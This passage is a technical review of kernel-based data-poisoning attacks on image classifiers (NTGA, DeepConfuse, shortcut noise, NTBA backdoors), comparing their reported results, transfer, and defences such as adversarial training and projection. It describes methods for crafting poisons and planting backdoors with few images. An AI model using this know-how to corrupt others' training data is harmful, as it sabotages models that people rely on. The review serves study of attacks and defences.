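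| ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 41.10 | 33.29 | 52.51 | 81.45 | 36.53 | 39.68 | 89.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71 | 54.99 | 37.79 | 59.57 | 83.16 | 42.59 | 47.36 | 90.82 |

With the convolutional surrogate, ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 91.92% to 33.29% and DenseNet-121's from 92.71% to 37.79%. The fully connected surrogate reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.53%, even though its kernel does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A learning curve in Yuan and Wu's code repository shows DenseNet-121 at about 100% accuracy on the poisoned training images and about 37% on clean test images, so the damage does not come from a failure to train.

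The strongest poison did about as much damage to victims that train very differently from the kernel formula as to the fully connected victim that matches the surrogate. The fully connected victim lost 73% of its accuracy above guessing, ResNet-18 lost 72%, and DenseNet-121 lost 66%. ResNet-18 was trained with cross-entropy loss, image augmentation, and a high initial learning rate, which can take a finite network well away from the kernel's predictions. There is therefore little sign in the table that the poison relied on the kernel describing the victim accurately. This comparison is rough, because the victims differ in many ways at once and Yuan and Wu did not measure how far any victim's kernel moved during training.

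Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's helped, but not reliably. Yuan and Wu conclude that the fully connected surrogate is generally better against fully connected victims and the convolutional surrogate against convolutional ones. This holds for four of the five victims when the strongest poison from each surrogate is compared. The exception is the small convolutional network, which has the same layers as the convolutional surrogate. The convolutional kernel lowered its accuracy to 40.5%, while the fully connected kernel lowered it to 36.1%. The two surrogates also produced similar-looking perturbations. Yuan and Wu suggest this is because the convolutional surrogate lacks global average pooling (averaging each channel over the whole image), and infinitely wide convolutional networks without it behave much like fully connected ones. If so, the experiments compare two fairly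 similar kernels and don't show how well the kernel of a modern convolutional design would have worked.

### MNIST and ImageNet

On MNIST, Yuan and Wu tested only the three smaller victims. The poisons cut the fully connected network's accuracy from 96.3% to 1.2% and the ReLU version's from 97.9% to 2.1%. Guessing would give 10%, so these two networks must have learned to give wrong answers. The small convolutional network was less affected, scoring 15.6% with poisons made using its own surrogate and 26.0% with poisons made using the fully connected one.

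The ImageNet results are weaker, even though the perturbation limit was three times as large as on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 fell from 99.8% to 76.4% with either surrogate. DenseNet-121 fell from 98.4% to 72.8% with the fully connected surrogate and to 74.0% with the convolutional one. With two classes, guessing scores 50%, so both networks lost only about half of their advantage over guessing. The largest drop was on the small convolutional network, from 96.0% to 62.4%. Feng and colleagues assembled a version of this dataset with only 100 test images, so an accuracy near 76% is uncertain by about four percentage points. Repeating the training five times does not reduce this uncertainty if the test images stay the same.

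Only early poisons worked well on ImageNet. ResNet-18's accuracy was lowest at $t=1$ with both surrogates and had returned to about 98% at $t=4{,}096$. The attack times that worked best against fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 would have been of little use for large photographs.

### Why poisons for the fully trained kernel fail

The last column of the table shows poisons computed for $t=\infty$, which attack the surrogate at the end of its training. With the fully connected surrogate, this poison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only two points, to 89.90%. The small drop looks odd at first, because one might expect the victim's training to end in the same place as the surrogate's.

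Yuan and Wu explain this by early stopping. In their account, the poison's harm can depend on patterns with tiny eigenvalues, and the victim stops training before it learns them. The results for the matched victims fit this account, since the same poison lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by only six points on CIFAR-10 and seven on MNIST.

Yuan and Wu do not discuss a second possible explanation. Patterns with tiny eigenvalues depend on fine details of the kernel, so a poison that relies on them may be too specific to one architecture. One MNIST result suggests this. The $t=\infty$ poison from the convolutional surrogate cut the matching convolutional network's accuracy from 99.5% to 30.9%, but left the two fully connected networks at 78.1% and 87.8%. Early poisons from the same surrogate brought all three below 25%.

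When the attack used the fully trained kernel ($t=\infty$) on CIFAR-10, one large step did more harm to real networks than ten small ones in nine of the ten pairings of surrogate and victim. The small convolutional network reached 62.8% accuracy after a one-step poison from the fully connected surrogate and 77.4% after a ten-step one. The extra steps may have fitted the poison too closely to the kernel, or they may have pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled, leaving a smaller perturbation. At $t=8$, a one-step poison from the convolutional surrogate left ResNet-18 at 32.5% accuracy, about the same as the ten-step one.

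Training a matching finite network on a $t=\infty$ poison far past its early-stopping point could separate the two explanations. If early stopping protects the network, its accuracy should eventually collapse. Yuan and Wu followed the kernel's predictions that far but did not do the same for a real network.

### Why early poisons look blurred

Perturbations made at small $t$ also look smoother, with large patches of similar colour, while those at $t=\infty$ are fine-grained. Yuan and Wu could see no difference except in hue between the clean and poisoned versions of the ImageNet examples in their repository.

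They attribute the smoothness to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks fitted to a sum of waves learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were larger. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) traces this bias to the kernel's eigenvalues and proves that the simplest functions are the easiest to learn when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

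A low-frequency function, whose output changes slowly as its input changes, is different from a low-frequency image, whose colours change slowly across the picture. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, examined the two separately and found that they are connected, because spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images. But a fully connected kernel cannot prefer smooth images by itself, because shuffling the pixels turns a smooth image into noise without changing the kernel's scores.

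The early-time formula suggests where the smoothness comes from. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1. At the very start of training, the score of a validation image $x_v$ is roughly $\eta t\sum_i k(x_v,x_i)\,y_i$. A fully connected kernel depends only on the lengths of the two images and their inner product, so its gradient with respect to a training image has the form

$$\nabla_{x_i}k(x_v,x_i)=a\,x_v+b\,x_i,$$

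where $a$ and $b$ are numbers, and $a$ is normally positive. To push all the validation scores towards the wrong answer, the attacker moves the training image in the direction

$$-\,y_i\sum_v y_v\,\big(a\,x_v+b\,x_i\big).$$

If $a$ and $b$ vary little between pairs and the classes have equally many validation images, the terms in $x_i$ cancel. The remainder is proportional to the average image of the other class minus the average image of the training image's own class. An average of a thousand photographs is blurry, so the perturbation is also blurry and nearly the same for every image in the class.

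This would also explain the change of hue. Photographs of jellyfish are mostly blue and those of bulbuls are not, so the two averages probably differ mainly in colour. It would also explain the accuracies below 10% on MNIST. If every training image of a class carries a faint image of the other classes, a network that learns to classify by the faint image will misclassify clean images. The calculation covers only the very start of training and the fully connected kernel, but the early poisons worked best against ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

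### Poisons that networks learn quickly

Early poisons, whatever their origin, should still work when training is stopped early if real networks also learn them early. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* by training ResNet-18 on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, none of them made by NTGA. For each version, they recorded how many passes over the data it took for the training loss to fall below 0.5, and the highest test accuracy the network reached in 100 passes. The faster the network learned the poisoned data, the lower its peak accuracy tended to be.

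Peak accuracy is a much stricter measure of a poison than accuracy at the end of training. One error-maximising poison left the network with a final accuracy of 8.2%, but a victim who stopped training after the eighth pass would have had 57.3%. Yuan and Wu's use of early stopping therefore makes their numbers more credible than many final accuracies in this literature, as long as their victims decided when to stop using clean held-out images, which a real victim who collects only poisoned data would not have.

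Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also made perturbations without a surrogate by giving every image in a class the same random pattern. With smooth random patterns, peak accuracy was between 43% and 54%, except for the most detailed kind, which gave 76%. The simplest patterns were not the most harmful, so smoothness alone does not determine the damage. A pattern of four plain coloured squares reduced accuracy the most, to a peak of 24.5%. This was lower than the 33.3% for NTGA's best ten-step poison, and the pattern required no kernel or optimisation.

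### The two rival attacks

Yuan and Wu found that NTGA beat two earlier attacks, one of which was designed for a different setting. In *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise*, Chan-Hon-Tong (2018) developed that attack, the Return Favor Attack, against victims that extract features with a frozen pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on top. In that setting, changing each pixel value by about 1% cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 48%. The attacker used the test set to compute the bad target weights.

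Yuan and Wu instead trained every layer of their victim networks from scratch. The Return Favor Attack still lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks from 49.6% to 37.8%, but ResNet-18 stayed at 88.8% or higher. An attack that steers the last layer on top of fixed features has little control over a network that can learn new ones. NTGA's large lead over this attack is therefore weak evidence about the effect of infinite width.

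DeepConfuse, which trains a network to generate the noise, is a better comparison. In each of 500 trials, a classifier starts from new random weights and trains on the noisy images. At every step, the method computes how the next update would change the classifier and adjusts the generator so that the updated classifier does worse on clean images. It differentiates through one update at a time instead of through the whole training run.

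Yuan and Wu call DeepConfuse a white-box method because, they say, nothing in its design handles unknown weights. This is hard to reconcile with its 500 random restarts, which force the generator to find noise that works for many different starting weights. They credit NTGA's transfer partly to the infinite ensemble of random networks behind its kernel, but DeepConfuse also uses a finite ensemble of them.

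DeepConfuse's poisons also transferred. In Yuan and Wu's tests, they lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 41.10%, about 87% of the drop achieved by the best kernel poison in the table. The kernel's advantage was larger on DenseNet-121, where accuracy fell to 37.8% with the kernel poison and 55.0% with DeepConfuse. Feng and colleagues had already reported transfer from their finite surrogate to several deep convolutional designs and, on MNIST, even to random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks. They also gave a trained CIFAR-10 classifier only the noise, and it predicted the labels of the underlying test images 73% of the time, so it had learned to use the noise to predict labels.

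The size of NTGA's lead also depends on whose DeepConfuse results one uses. The following accuracies are for small convolutional networks of the same kind as the surrogate.

| Dataset | DeepConfuse, reported by Feng and colleagues | DeepConfuse, run by Yuan and Wu | Best NTGA poison from the matching surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 46.21 | 15.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.77 | 44.84 | 40.52 |
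| ImageNet, two classes | 54.2 | 93.0 | 77.0 |

The perturbation limits were nearly the same. Yuan and Wu used the released code with a surrogate of their own design, which had no pooling, and tested the attack on a network of the same design. Either change might explain why DeepConfuse did so much worse in their experiments. The first column makes NTGA's lead look fragile, but it does not prove that DeepConfuse is the stronger attack, because the networks differ.

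Later comparisons of NTGA with rival attacks have not always been careful. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) lists 28.77% for DeepConfuse next to 33.29% for NTGA, but these figures match the original papers' results for different networks, a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18 respectively. Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that NTGA failed to outperform its two rivals in Yuan and Wu's gray-box tests, but it outperformed both in the published results. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's own test, on a ResNet-50, DeepConfuse outperformed NTGA.

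### Blocks, mixtures and other kernels

One of several smaller experiments on the attack's settings varied the block size. Larger blocks did more harm to every victim, as they did to ResNet-18. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 images lowered the matched fully connected network's accuracy only from 22.8% to 20.6%, but it lowered the accuracy of the small convolutional network and DenseNet-121 by 11 points each. The damage to those two had not levelled off, and still larger blocks might have made the fully connected surrogate look better. But Yuan and Wu needed 34 minutes to optimise a block of 4,000 images, compared with 3.5 minutes for a block of 1,000.

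Yuan and Wu also trained networks on mixtures of poisoned and clean images, since a real victim may collect data from several sources. NTGA did more harm than its rivals in every mixture they tried, but accuracy did not drop much when a fair amount of the data was clean. They think this result still offers the data owner some consolation, because the victim might as well discard the poisoned images. But the poisoned images are worthless to the victim only if adding them does not improve accuracy over training on the clean images alone, and Yuan and Wu did not report that comparison.

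They then varied the weight and bias variances that the kernel assumes for a network's random starting weights. Four combinations gave about equally strong poisons, with ResNet-18's accuracy between 36.0% and 40.2%. All four lay on the critical line, a narrow range of variances in which signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through many layers. An attacker doesn't need to tune the variances closely as long as they stay in that range.

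The test on 1,200 other kernels covered far more settings, with 30 depths up to about 100 layers and 40 weight variances, but it involved no finite networks. Its small training set also kept the kernels' accuracy low even without poisoning, which left little room for a drop. The colour scale in Yuan and Wu's CIFAR-10 plots ends at 37%.

### Width was never varied on its own

None of the 2021 experiments changes only the width of the surrogate, so they can't show whether infinite width makes a better one. NTGA and DeepConfuse differ in surrogate width, but also in the loss they attack, in how they represent the noise, and in whether they measure damage on separate validation images or on the clean training images. Any of these differences could produce the eight-point gap on ResNet-18. The choice of attack time affects accuracy far more. With the convolutional surrogate, moving $t$ from 8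 to infinity raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 33.3% to 81.5%. At $t=512$, the infinite-width poison left accuracy at 44.8% and so already did less harm than DeepConfuse.

Yuan and Wu varied width in their smoothness test, but they measured only the curvature of the loss, not transfer. The wider networks had more even curvature, which is compatible with better transfer.

A surrogate that produces highly transferable adversarial examples need not produce the best poisons, so results on attacks against already trained networks are a poor substitute for tests that train networks on the poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared two error-maximising poisons, one made with 250 optimisation steps and the other with 100. Used as ordinary adversarial examples, the 250-step images fooled four other networks 92% of the time on average, and the 100-step images 80% of the time. But training on the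 250-step images gave a peak accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 45.0% for the 100-step images, which makes the 250-step images the weaker poison by that measure.

The missing experiment would have been possible with the same formula, which accepts any kernel, including the empirical kernel of a finite network at initialisation. An attacker could compute poisons from networks 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 neurons wide and from the infinite-width limit, keeping the loss, attack time, block size and number of steps the same, and then train the same set of victims on each. Narrow networks have noisier kernels, so one would also want to average the kernel over many random initialisations at each width, to separate the benefit of width from the benefit of averaging. If the poisons from narrow networks were just as harmful, the infinite limit would be convenient for the attacker, because it gives a formula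 without sampling any weights, but it would not explain why the poison transfers.

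## Later tests of the kernel-made poisons and of why they transfer

Most researchers who later studied NTGA downloaded the poisoned datasets that Yuan and Wu had released instead of rerunning the attack. They trained their own networks on these datasets and compared the damage with what other poisons caused. NTGA transferred in these tests too, even to a kind of network that the 2021 experiments hadn't included. But poisons made without any kernel also transferred, and they usually did more damage. This suggests a simpler explanation for the transfer, which is that the perturbations form a pattern that almost any network learns easily.

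For each of the two surrogates, Yuan and Wu released one poisoned version of CIFAR-10 with $t=1$ and one with the best $t$ they had found. Later papers don't say clearly which version they used, so differences of a few points between their results mean little.

### NTGA against newer poisons

In the newest comparison, Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table lists their results beside the ResNet-18 results from *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023). It shows test accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger poison.

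| Training data | ResNet-18, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50, Hapuarachchi and Xiong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | not reported |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 55.32 |
| DeepConfuse | not tested | 40.21 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.56 | 30.76 |
| Error-maximising noise | 7.96 | 76.56 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 52.88 |
| Synthetic noise | 25.75 | 47.30 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 32.21 |
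| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 57.95 |

None of the methods compared with NTGA uses an infinite-width kernel. DeepConfuse uses a finite classifier, and error-maximising noise uses a single trained network. Error-minimising noise pushes the training loss of a finite network towards zero, so that the network seems to have nothing to learn from the images, and the robust version does the same for a network undergoing adversarial training. The last three methods in the table need no surrogate. Synthetic noise comes from random clusters, one per class. The one-pixel shortcut changes one pixel, at the same position in every image of a class. In autoregressive noise, a rule that differs between classes computes each value from its neighbours.

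NTGA was the weakest of the eleven poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested on ResNet-18, and sixth of eight in the 2026 test. Error-maximising noise went from the strongest poison in the table to the weakest. A ranking that changes this much with the victim and the training recipe is weak evidence about the poisons in general.

The 2026 victim was also unusual, because Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained network and trained it for 30 passes at a low learning rate of 0.001, without augmentation. A pretrained network already has useful features, so it may rely less on the patterns the poison adds. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) studies this weakness of unlearnable data. Pretraining also breaks an assumption of NTGA's formula, which averages over random starting weights. If the weights moved little in this training, some kernel might still describe it, but that kernel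 would depend on the pretrained weights. Without an accuracy for clean data, we can't tell how much of the gap between 55% and a normal score the poison caused.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) compared NTGA and other poisons on a wider range of victims, from networks with two or three layers to deep convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The paper's new method did the most damage to every victim. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had also tested NTGA on a vision transformer, where it cut accuracy from 85.0% to 32.7%. Neither of NTGA's surrogates resembles a transformer, so the poison's ability to transfer can't depend much on matching the victim's design.

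Besides misreporting the gray-box tests of 2021, Hapuarachchi and Xiong date NTGA to 2018, although it appeared in 2021. They suggest that the kernel may be the reason such attacks transfer, and cite as a second example a test-time attack that Tsilivis and Kempe published in 2022 in *The NTK Adversary*. This attack computes adversarial perturbations from a kernel formula without access to the victim, and nearly matches a standard attack that uses the victim's own gradients. Hapuarachchi and Xiong call it the only other attack built on the NTK, overlooking the backdoor attack NTBA from the same year. Two transferable attacks that both use a kernel are weak evidence for their explanation, because many attacks without one also transfer.

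### The case for an easy pattern

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, by Yu and colleagues, tested the perturbations by themselves. They subtracted the clean images from the poisoned ones, gave each difference the label of its image, and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier correctly labelled 100% of the perturbations from NTGA, DeepConfuse and error-minimising noise, and at least 91.5% of those from error-maximising noise, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Although these attacks have quite different objectives, a very simple model can predict the labels from the perturbations that each produces.

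On this account, the poison is a shortcut. A network in training can lower its loss by learning what a bulbul looks like or by learning the faint pattern present in every bulbul training image, and the pattern is easier to learn. Clean test images lack the pattern, so the network fails on them. This explanation doesn't require the victim network to behave like a kernel machine.

Yu and colleagues then made such a pattern without a surrogate model. They drew random points in clusters, one cluster per class, turned each coordinate into a flat square patch, and added the results to the images as noise. Generating the noise took a few seconds on one processor core and didn't use the images. The noise transferred between architectures, leaving ResNet-18 at 13.5% accuracy, DenseNet-121 at 10.6% and VGG-11, an older convolutional network, at 28.3%. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy more than NTGA's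 best poison did, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because Yu and colleagues limited the total perturbation, while NTGA limits the change to each pixel value.

Linear separability is not enough for an attack to succeed, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it is. In their own control experiment, they left out the patches and gave every pixel its own random value. The noise was still linearly separable, but networks trained with ordinary random crops and flips kept a high test accuracy. The pattern also has to survive being shifted and mirrored, and per-pixel noise does not, unlike large patches. NTGA's early poisons consist largely of broad areas of similar colour, so they probably survive these changes too.

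*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) used a linear classifier as its only surrogate to make data unlearnable for deep networks. The method trains the classifier on the clean images, then uses it to compute perturbations that hide each image's content and tie the noise linearly to the label. This is some evidence against Yuan and Wu's dismissal of convex surrogates, since a linear classifier is among the simplest of them. Unlike the older attacks on linear models, however, this one plants a shortcut in the whole dataset.

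### Two very different measurements

Someone who collects poisoned images can't subtract the clean originals to isolate the added pattern, so it matters whether a linear model can also detect the pattern in the whole images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to whole images and got 99.79% training accuracy on NTGA data, against 48.04% on clean data. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) had already proposed detecting poisoned datasets by checking whether a simple network fits them too well, after finding that a linear network fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. Hapuarachchi and Xiong nevertheless say nobody had tested whole images this way before.

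Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had earlier run the same test in an appendix and got 31.48% on NTGA images and 53.94% on clean ones, which contradicts the later result. They concluded that NTGA's images are the least linearly separable of all. The two papers roughly agree about error-minimising, robust error-minimising and autoregressive noise, so the disagreement seems specific to NTGA.

The lower figure is probably a mistake. A linear model with 3,072 inputs, one per pixel value, can partly memorise 40,000 images (the size of NTGA's CIFAR-10 training set) even if the labels are random. In a least-squares fit, an image's own label makes up on average about $3{,}072/40{,}000$, or 7.7%, of the model's response to it. With ten classes, that is enough to pick the right label roughly 31% of the time instead of 10%, so an accuracy of 31.48% is what one would expect if the images and labels had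 been mismatched. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention elsewhere that they left NTGA out of a gallery of sample images because of the ordering of the public files. Their main experiments don't seem to have this problem, and one of them would hardly have worked if NTGA's images had no pattern that a linear model could learn.

### Taking the pattern out

That experiment removes whatever a linear model finds most useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained logistic regression on the poisoned images, which gives one weight vector per class, or ten directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They turned these into a set of perpendicular directions $Q$ and replaced each image $x$ by

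$$x-QQ^{\top}x,$$

which deletes the part of the image that lies along them. Then they trained a ResNet-18 on what was left.

On NTGA data, accuracy rose from 40.78% to 82.21%. The procedure also deletes some real content, and clean data treated the same way gave 90.16%. Measured against that baseline, the procedure undid about 84% of the damage, and about 81% with the vision transformer. Most of the harm thus depended on ten directions that a linear model can find from the poisoned images alone.

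The method was meant for poisons that give every image in a class the same perturbation, and it restored ResNet-18's accuracy to between 87% and 90% on those. It left accuracy below 15% on error-maximising and autoregressive noise, which vary from image to image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised that the method worked on NTGA, which computes a separate perturbation for each image. This is less surprising given the formula for small $t$, the very start of training, which gives nearly the same perturbation to every image in a class.

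This is evidence against the idea that NTGA works through the subtle joint effect of thousands of perturbations, at least for the version tested. It is weaker evidence about the kernel. An infinitely wide network trained on the cleaned images might recover in the same way, since the pattern presumably works against the kernel too. Running kernel regression on the projected data would settle this and would take little compute.

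### A poison without a linear pattern

Autoregressive noise shows that an effective poison need not be linearly separable, contrary to the strong form of the shortcut theory. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of the perturbations, a smaller share than for clean images, yet the noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the perturbations, however, and the researchers suggest that "simple" is a better description than "linear" of the property that matters.

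Whether a pattern is simple depends on the network learning it. An autoregressive rule relates neighbouring pixels, as a convolutional filter does, while a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* found that autoregressive noise was among the poisons that worked on modern deep networks but did poorly on shallow ones. The paper does not name NTGA among these poisons.

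The kernel still has a role, because which patterns are easy depends on the learner, and an attack aimed at a small $t$ favours the patterns that the kernel learns first. If most architectures also learn the easiest few of these first, the poison transfers, even if the kernel describes the rest of the victim's training badly. A linear classifier might identify those few patterns too.

### What the poisoned networks learned

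A network trained on NTGA data can still learn useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on this data, froze all but the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. It reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% when they applied the same procedure to a network with random, untrained weights. Three other architectures scored 13 to 23 points higher than their untrained versions. The ResNet-18's features kept improving during training, even though its accuracy on clean images stayed low.

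The authors take this as a warning for data owners, because a network can extract useful information from images that were supposed to be protected. The practical threat looks mild. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same number of clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached 82.6% accuracy. Anyone with 5,000 clean images would do much better to train on those.

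The result is more interesting as evidence about the kernel. In lazy training, a network's internal features hardly change, so fitting a new last layer should improve little on the untrained network. A gain of 21 points suggests that the victim was learning features and the poison worked anyway. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured how far the network's kernel moved, and even small changes in many features can give a new last layer some information. But it is closer to a test of the kernel explanation than any of the benchmark rankings are.

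### Where the transfer stops

Adversarial training removes most of NTGA's effect because it perturbs the images anew at every step, which teaches the network to ignore small changes. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained VGG-19 this way, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and got 83.41% accuracy on NTGA data. Clean data typically gives about 85%. With changes of up to 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 84.85% on ResNet-18, compared with 87.16% on clean data.

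Both explanations predict this result. A network that ignores small changes will ignore a faint pattern, and the kernel formula does not describe training on images that change at every step. Results for the other poisons confirm that this test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Synthetic noise, which has nothing to do with kernels, lost its effect just as NTGA did (85.84%). The one-pixel shortcut is as easy a pattern as one could design, but it survived (12.20%) because the change to its one pixel has no size limit. Robust error-minimising noise, designed for this defence, also held up fairly well (51.09%). Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest giving NTGA an adversarially trained surrogate too, which would need a new formula.

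Simple image processing also works against the poisons. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023), which found that JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale weaken NTGA and many other poisons. They also cite Hapuarachchi's own earlier work with blurring and changes to the colour channels. The success of greyscale conversion fits the pattern explanation particularly well, because NTGA's ImageNet pictures show a shift in hue. It doesn't rule out the kernel explanation, since converting the images also changes every kernel score.

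Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a 2024 paper by Wang, Zhu and Gao, who found that NTGA also fails against contrastive learning. Their tests used SimCLR, which first trains a network without labels to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. A shortcut from pattern to label doesn't help the network at this stage because there are no labels to predict. The kernel formula doesn't apply either, because it includes the labels. SimCLR also distorts colours heavily, which may by itself account for some of the failure.

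The defences therefore show what kind of perturbation NTGA makes, and that data owners should not rely on it, but they do not explain why it transfers. Testing that would require varying how lazy the victim's training is, for instance by changing the network's output scale, while keeping the data and architecture fixed, to see whether the poison weakens.

### Differentiating through a real network

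*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) showed how to differentiate through a deep network's whole training run at scale, which had looked impractical in 2021. A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to some choice made before training, such as the value of a pixel in the training set. The kernel formula was a way to avoid computing this gradient.

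The obstacle was memory, because the calculation visits every state of the network in reverse order, from the end of training to the beginning, and storing all of them takes too much space. The algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues keeps a few snapshots and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs a state in between. If it divides training into $k$ segments, and each segment into $k$ again, a run of $T$ steps needs about $k\log_k T$ stored states and $1+\log_k T$ passes through training. For 1,000 steps and $k=10$, that is around 30 states and four passes. The gradients are exact, and the method has worked on models with up to two billion parameters.

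With ordinary training routines, exact gradients were often infinite or useless because the trained network responded too erratically to small changes in its data. Engstrom and colleagues measured this by nudging the pixels of 1,000 training images, retraining, nudging them further in the same direction, and checking whether the final weights kept moving the same way. They then looked for changes to the network that made its response smoother, and found that smoother versions were easier to attack by gradient ascent.

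Making the network wider was one change that helped. This supports Yuan and Wu's smoothness argument better than their own evidence did, because it comes from measuring how the retrained network responds to its data. But moving the normalisation layers ahead of the nonlinearities and shrinking the network's output were both crucial, and the output was ten times smaller for the poisoning experiment. By Chizat and colleagues' argument, shrinking the output should make training less lazy. If so, a network can respond smoothly to changes in its data while far from the kernel regime.

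For the attack, Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed the metagradient of the loss on separate validation images. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack of this kind lowered it by less than one percentage point. They then added the same poisons to the training set of a standard version of the network, without the smoothing changes, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the effect therefore remained when the victim was trained differently, though they report no test on a different architecture.

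These numbers can't be compared with NTGA's, because the attacker here changed only 2.5% of the images but could alter them in any way, including their labels. Engstrom and colleagues mention protecting published data as a future use but did not test it.

Their work removes one of the two original reasons for using a kernel, which was that the true gradient was infeasible to compute. The kernel may still need less compute, since each step of metagradient ascent takes several training runs. The other reason was that a kernel represents unknown victims better than any single finite network could. An attacker can now test this by computing invisible perturbations for the whole dataset through a finite network's own training and checking whether they transfer as well as NTGA's.

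## Backdoor poisons and the choice of kernel

An attacker who wants a closed-form formula can take the kernel from a trained finite network instead of an infinitely wide one. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh did this to plant backdoors, and also tried two other kernels against the same real network. Theirs is the most direct comparison of kernels as surrogates for poisoning, and the infinite-width kernel did badly.

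### How NTBA designs its poisons

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by picking random images from one class, adding the trigger and labeling them as the class they want the model to predict. Hayase and Oh wanted to do the same with far fewer images. In their Neural Tangent Backdoor Attack (NTBA), the attacker first trains the victim's architecture on clean data until the loss stops falling. The attacker then computes the empirical kernel from the final weights, and kernel regression with that kernel serves as the surrogate.

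To choose starting images, the attacker adds the trigger to every training image and picks, one at a time, those that most improve the attack on the surrogate. An optimiser then adjusts their pixels. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\big\|\,k(X_T,X)\,K^{-1}Y-Y_T\,\big\|^2,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the clean training images plus the poisons, with their labels. The set $X_T$ holds clean validation images with their true labels, and copies of them that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The surrogate should therefore stay accurate on clean images and give the wrong answer on triggered ones.

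To use NTBA, the attacker has to know the victim's architecture and at least part of its training data, whereas NTGA requires no knowledge of the victim network. NTBA's poisons are also mislabelled, so it is not a clean-label attack.

The formula has no exponential term, so it describes a surrogate trained for infinite time ($t=\infty$). It also assumes that the surrogate's predictions start at zero even though its features are those of a fully trained network. A real victim network learns its features from the poisoned data while it fits the labels.

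### Three kernels against one network

The victim network was a WideResNet-34-5, a wide residual network with about ten million weights. Hayase and Oh left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, because their kernel software did not support it. They trained the network on two classes of CIFAR-10, trucks and deer, which are easy to tell apart and therefore relatively hard to backdoor. The two classes provided 8,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. The trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes meant to make the network classify a truck as a deer. The attack success rate is the share of trucks with the trigger that the network classifies as deer.

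With 10 poisons, the success rates on the real network were as follows.

| How the attacker made the 10 poisons | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained network's kernel, full method | 72.1 |
| Infinite-width kernel, full method | 23.1 |
| Kernel at random initialisation, full method | 11.3 |
| Trained network's kernel, starting from random noise | 12.0 |
| Trained network's kernel, starting images without optimisation | 16.2 |
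| Random trucks with the trigger, no kernel | 21.3 |

All three kernels produced poisons that worked well on kernel regression with the same kernel, but only those from the trained network's kernel also worked well on the network. Poisons from the infinite-width kernel did barely better there than adding the trigger to random trucks, and those from the kernel at random initialisation did worse.

The trained and untrained kernels come from networks of the same design and width, so the 61-point gap between them must come from how training changes the kernel. Hayase and Oh tested kernels taken at different points in training. Most of the improvement came early, with the attack much stronger after a single pass over the data, but it kept improving until the network converged. The gap between the infinite-width kernel and the untrained one is harder to interpret, because the infinite-width kernel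 also averages over all random initialisations.

In a test of how much data the attacker needs, Hayase and Oh report that 10 poisons succeed 96.3% of the time when the attacker knows all the data and 73.4% when the attacker knows a quarter of it. They do not explain why the main experiment gave only 72.1%. If repeated runs can differ by 24 points, the difference between 11% and 23% may mean little, but the trained kernel's lead is too large to dismiss for that reason.

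The result need not conflict with the success of NTGA, whose infinite-width poisons cut the accuracy of many real networks. NTGA alters the whole training set and can plant a pattern that almost any network learns. With only ten poisons among 8,000 images, an attack has to exploit the details of how the victim generalises from each poison, so errors in the kernel should matter much more. This fits the view that NTGA's transfer doesn't depend on an accurate kernel.

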